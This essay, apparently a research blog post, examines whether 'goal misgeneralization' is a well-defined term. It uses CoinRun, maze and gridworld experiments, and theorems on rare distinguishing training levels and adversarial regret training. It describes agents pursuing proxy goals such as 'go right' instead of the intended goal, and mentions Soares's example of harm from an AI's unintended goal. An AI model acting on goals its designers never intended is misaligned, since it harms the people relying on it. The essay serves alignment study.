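The post reports no experiments, and a commenter suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more. Goodman's puzzle also applies to networks, because what is simple for a network depends on its design, just as what is simple for a speaker depends on the speaker's vocabulary. Brown and Young's maze agents, for example, responded more to shape than to color. But if the post's idea is even roughly correct, going right was a more natural generalization in CoinRun than the goal the designers had in mind.

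### What the "mis" could refer to

In his reply to Soares, Byrnes uses "misgeneralization" without assuming that any generalization is natural. By "generalization" he means only that an agent is trained in some situations and then acts in others. The "mis" means that the behavior is wrong from the programmer's point of view. He first wrote that the behavior made the programmer unhappy, then, after Joe objected, that it was "wrong with respect to the intended software behavior". If a programmer expects her code to do X and it does Y, she will tell a friend that it did the wrong thing, and the friend won't suppose that X was the natural outcome.

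Joe granted that "misgeneralization" could work like "misbehave" rather than "misfire", but he still thought it encouraged muddled thinking. He suggested "malgeneralization" for an outcome that somebody merely didn't like, though he wasn't fully happy with that term because people might take it to mean malicious generalization.

Byrnes's comparison with software is a good one. Suppose a program sorts names with all the capital letters before all the small ones. This is a bug for one customer and what another customer ordered. Whether it counts as a bug depends on the specification, but that doesn't make the answer arbitrary. The comparison is weaker when no specification covers the case. Byrnes allows the specification to be just an idea in the programmer's head, and the programmer may never have thought about the case that comes up. If the customer never thought about capital letters, she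 has found a gap in her request rather than a bug.

Someone else in the thread defended the term by saying that the agent's behavioral objective misgeneralizes, meaning the goal an observer can attribute to the agent to predict what it does. This avoids Soares's objection because it makes no claim about what the agent wants or which concepts it has. During training, an observer could predict the CoinRun agent's behavior by assuming it was trying to reach the coin, but this assumption no longer predicts its behavior once the coin is moved.

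The problem with this defense is that "go right" also predicted the agent's behavior in training, and it still does in the test. By that description, the agent's behavioral objective carried over perfectly, and only "get the coin", a description an observer had chosen, failed to carry over. On this account the observer misgeneralizes, which is coherent but isn't what people usually mean by "goal misgeneralization".

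A third proposal defines misgeneralization as falling short of the ideal policy that training should reach for an objective, given unlimited data and time. This doesn't work for CoinRun, where even unlimited levels of the usual kind wouldn't distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the right-hand end. The commenter who proposed it also noticed that an objective such as predicting the next word of human-written text makes sense only for a limited kind of data, so beyond that data there is no ideal for a language model to fall short of.

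The formal definition by Langosco and colleagues has a similar problem, since it measures the agent against a reward function that covers every possible state, including those that never came up in training. The CoinRun author who commented on Soares's post called it "generally sketchy" to extend the reward function beyond the training distribution, but didn't know of a definition with smaller flaws.

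How questionable it is to call the behavior misgeneralization depends on the experiment. In some experiments, the agent's choice is an error only if the designers decide it is. In others, the reward function already covers the test situation. In a few, pursuing the proxy had already reduced the agent's reward during training, and the agent still pursued it.

### Yellow gems and red lines

A maze agent trained on yellow diagonal lines usually chose a yellow gem over a red line when later offered both. In their caption, Langosco and colleagues are careful to count this as goal misgeneralization "if" the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems. This is the clearest case in which the verdict on the same choices depends entirely on what the designers wanted.

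| What the designers wanted | How often the agent succeeded | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of any color | At most 11% | Goal misgeneralization |
| Yellow objects of any shape | 89% | Success |
| Only yellow lines | Never | No available choice was right |

Every object that earned the agent a reward in training was both yellow and a line, so training gives no reason to prefer one row of the table over another. The designers could add a rule that rewards red lines, but they would be choosing it after training the agent. Langosco and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that more varied training or a different inductive bias may be necessary "to specify" the intended behavior. Joe's objection fully applies here. The experiment is a good way to learn which feature the agent goes by, but it doesn't show that the agent got anything wrong.

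In practice, the designer's purpose often settles which behavior counts as correct when the training doesn't. If a farmer trains a robot to pick ripe red apples and it starts picking tomatoes, she knows it is wrong without having to think about whether it should have gone by shape. Her verdict isn't arbitrary, but it comes from her reasons for wanting the robot, not from anything in its training.

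With language models, the missing part of the specification may be how people would have judged a different answer. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post by members of Shah's group to accompany their paper, discusses models that learn from human ratings. When such a model gives harmful advice, the post recommends asking how the raters would have reacted if it had politely declined. If they would have preferred that, the model has misgeneralized. If not, it did what they were rewarding, and the fault lies with the ratings. Shah's group expects this to become harder to judge as systems become more complicated. The test is sensible, but it relies on a guess about how people would have rated an answer they never saw.

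### A reward function written in advance

The usual terminology fits CoinRun better. The game gives the agent 10 points for touching the coin, wherever the coin is. The designers set that rule before training and kept it when they moved the coin, so the agent's test score is defined without anyone having to decide afterward what a coin halfway through the level is worth.

The same is true of the other maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent drawn as a mouse looks for cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner of a randomly generated maze. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent went to the corner instead.

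Joe's objection still has some force in these cases, because the agent receives only the numbers that the rule produces, never the rule itself. A rule that gave 10 points for reaching the right-hand end would have produced the same numbers and the same agent. A different designer might want an agent that completes levels quickly and use the coin only as a convenient way to mark the finish. She might write the same code as the real designers and get the same agent, but she would be pleased to see it run past a coin in the middle of a level.

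So nothing in the agent's history makes turning back for the coin the right way to continue. Running past it is an error only because the real designers wanted the agent to get the coin and had put that goal into the reward function beforehand. Byrnes's reply relies only on this fact. Joe is right that the word "misgeneralization" may mislead people about why the behavior counts as wrong, but that doesn't make the verdict arbitrary.

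### When the proxy had already cost the agent reward

Calling a result an error seems more justified if the agent had evidence against the proxy during training. Langosco and colleagues tried this in the cheese maze by placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and training agents with region sizes from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the corner itself was no longer a reliable place to find cheese.

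The result is less surprising if the agents had learned a slightly different proxy, "go to the upper right, then get any cheese you find there". An agent that did this would reach the cheese in every training maze, however large the region was, and would fail only when the cheese lay outside it. Widening the region would not penalize this agent, but it would penalize one that had learned to head for the exact corner, because that agent would miss cheese elsewhere in the region. Counting those misses would help to show which proxy an agent had learned.

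Letting the reward appear anywhere in the level removes this loophole. In CoinRun, agents became much better at pursuing the coin when 2% of the training levels had it in a random place, and more random levels helped further. If training used the usual 100,000 levels, that is 2,000 levels. A fairly small number of exceptions therefore changed what the network learned, which also counts against the idea that going right was overwhelmingly natural for it.

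Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what happens when the exceptions are rarer still. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal, with returns between 0 and 1. These levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. In all other levels, a policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal.

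Under their first theorem, if α is no larger than ε, ordinary training that stops within ε of the best average return can end with a policy that pursues the proxy. In deployment, such a policy can be optimal for the proxy and fall more than βC short under the intended goal. For example, with α at 1%, ε at 2%, β at 100% and C at 0.5, training could end with a policy that loses almost no return in training but more than half of the possible return in deployment.

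Rare levels have little influence because training averages over all levels. If a policy falls at most ε short of the best on average, it can fall up to ε/α short on the distinguishing levels, where α is the fraction of training levels that are distinguishing.

| Share of distinguishing levels | Largest average shortfall on them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 (no real limit) |

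The second theorem concerns training against an adversary. Let the *regret* of a policy π on a level θ be the amount by which it falls short of the best possible return there,

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

The adversary chooses the mixture of levels that gives the policy the most regret, and the policy is trained to minimize this worst-case regret. The theorem is that any policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment under the intended goal. Because the policy can see which level it is in, some policy does as well as possible in every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one in deployment.

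Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested ordinary and adversarial training in three gridworlds with a mouse. With ordinary training, agents kept going to the corner where the cheese usually was, or collecting more keys than they had chests to open, unless at least roughly 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the third gridworld, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. The adversarial methods did better on the whole, and all of them worked at 1% in the corner maze. The strongest adversary, which could edit levels and was given the best possible score on each, worked in every gridworld, even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

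That adversary used information that real designers usually don't have. When it had to estimate the best score from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. Agents rarely got a high score by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimates were unreliable and led the adversary to the wrong levels.

Joe's objection is weakest against an agent that still went to the corner after training with cheese elsewhere in 1% of levels. That agent is no longer judged only by a rule it never saw, because ignoring the cheese had reduced its reward in training. But there is more doubt about whether its behavior counts as generalization. An agent that ignores the cheese in the rare training levels, and then in similar test levels, may simply not have learned to handle the rare levels, rather than having generalized badly from what it learned. Much longer training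 made the agents slightly more reliable in the gridworld with the dish, which fits this explanation. In the maze with the yellow gem, by contrast, the agent certainly generalized, but nobody could say that it did so wrongly.

The second theorem takes the correct goal as a premise, so it does not show that good enough training will find the correct generalization without help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably favors the intended goal in levels that distinguish it from other goals, and they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. An adversary could fill the training set with yellow gems and red lines, but the designers would still have to decide how much reward each should earn.

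### Whether the danger depends on the word

Brown and Young use a more neutral term, "goal generalization", in their title. It lets an experimenter report that an agent chose by color without saying whether anyone wanted that. Changing the noun doesn't remove the standard, though, since Langosco and colleagues also write about "correct goal generalization". Naming the standard each time is clearer. An experimenter can say, for example, that the agent went right although the reward function gives points for the coin. This is wordier, and people who look for such failures will reasonably want a short name for them.

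The safety concern doesn't depend on calling the behavior misgeneralization. Langosco, writing on his own in an online discussion, calls evolution a good example of how selecting for X doesn't necessarily produce something that wants X. He doesn't think humans' misalignment with evolution shows that AIs will be misaligned, but he uses the comparison to notice ways training could produce goals that nobody asked for. The comparison doesn't imply that wanting X would have been the natural result.

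The concern is, if anything, more serious if Joe is right. Designers who believe in a natural correct generalization may expect training to find it unless something goes wrong. If none exists, the goal they have in mind is one of many that fit the training, and they need a specific reason to expect training to produce it.

The concern requires some standard, because otherwise nothing would count as harm. A simulated mouse that prefers gems to lines harms nobody. In Soares's example, the people in the cells are much worse off, and their objection to being there doesn't depend on how a concept of happiness ought to generalize.
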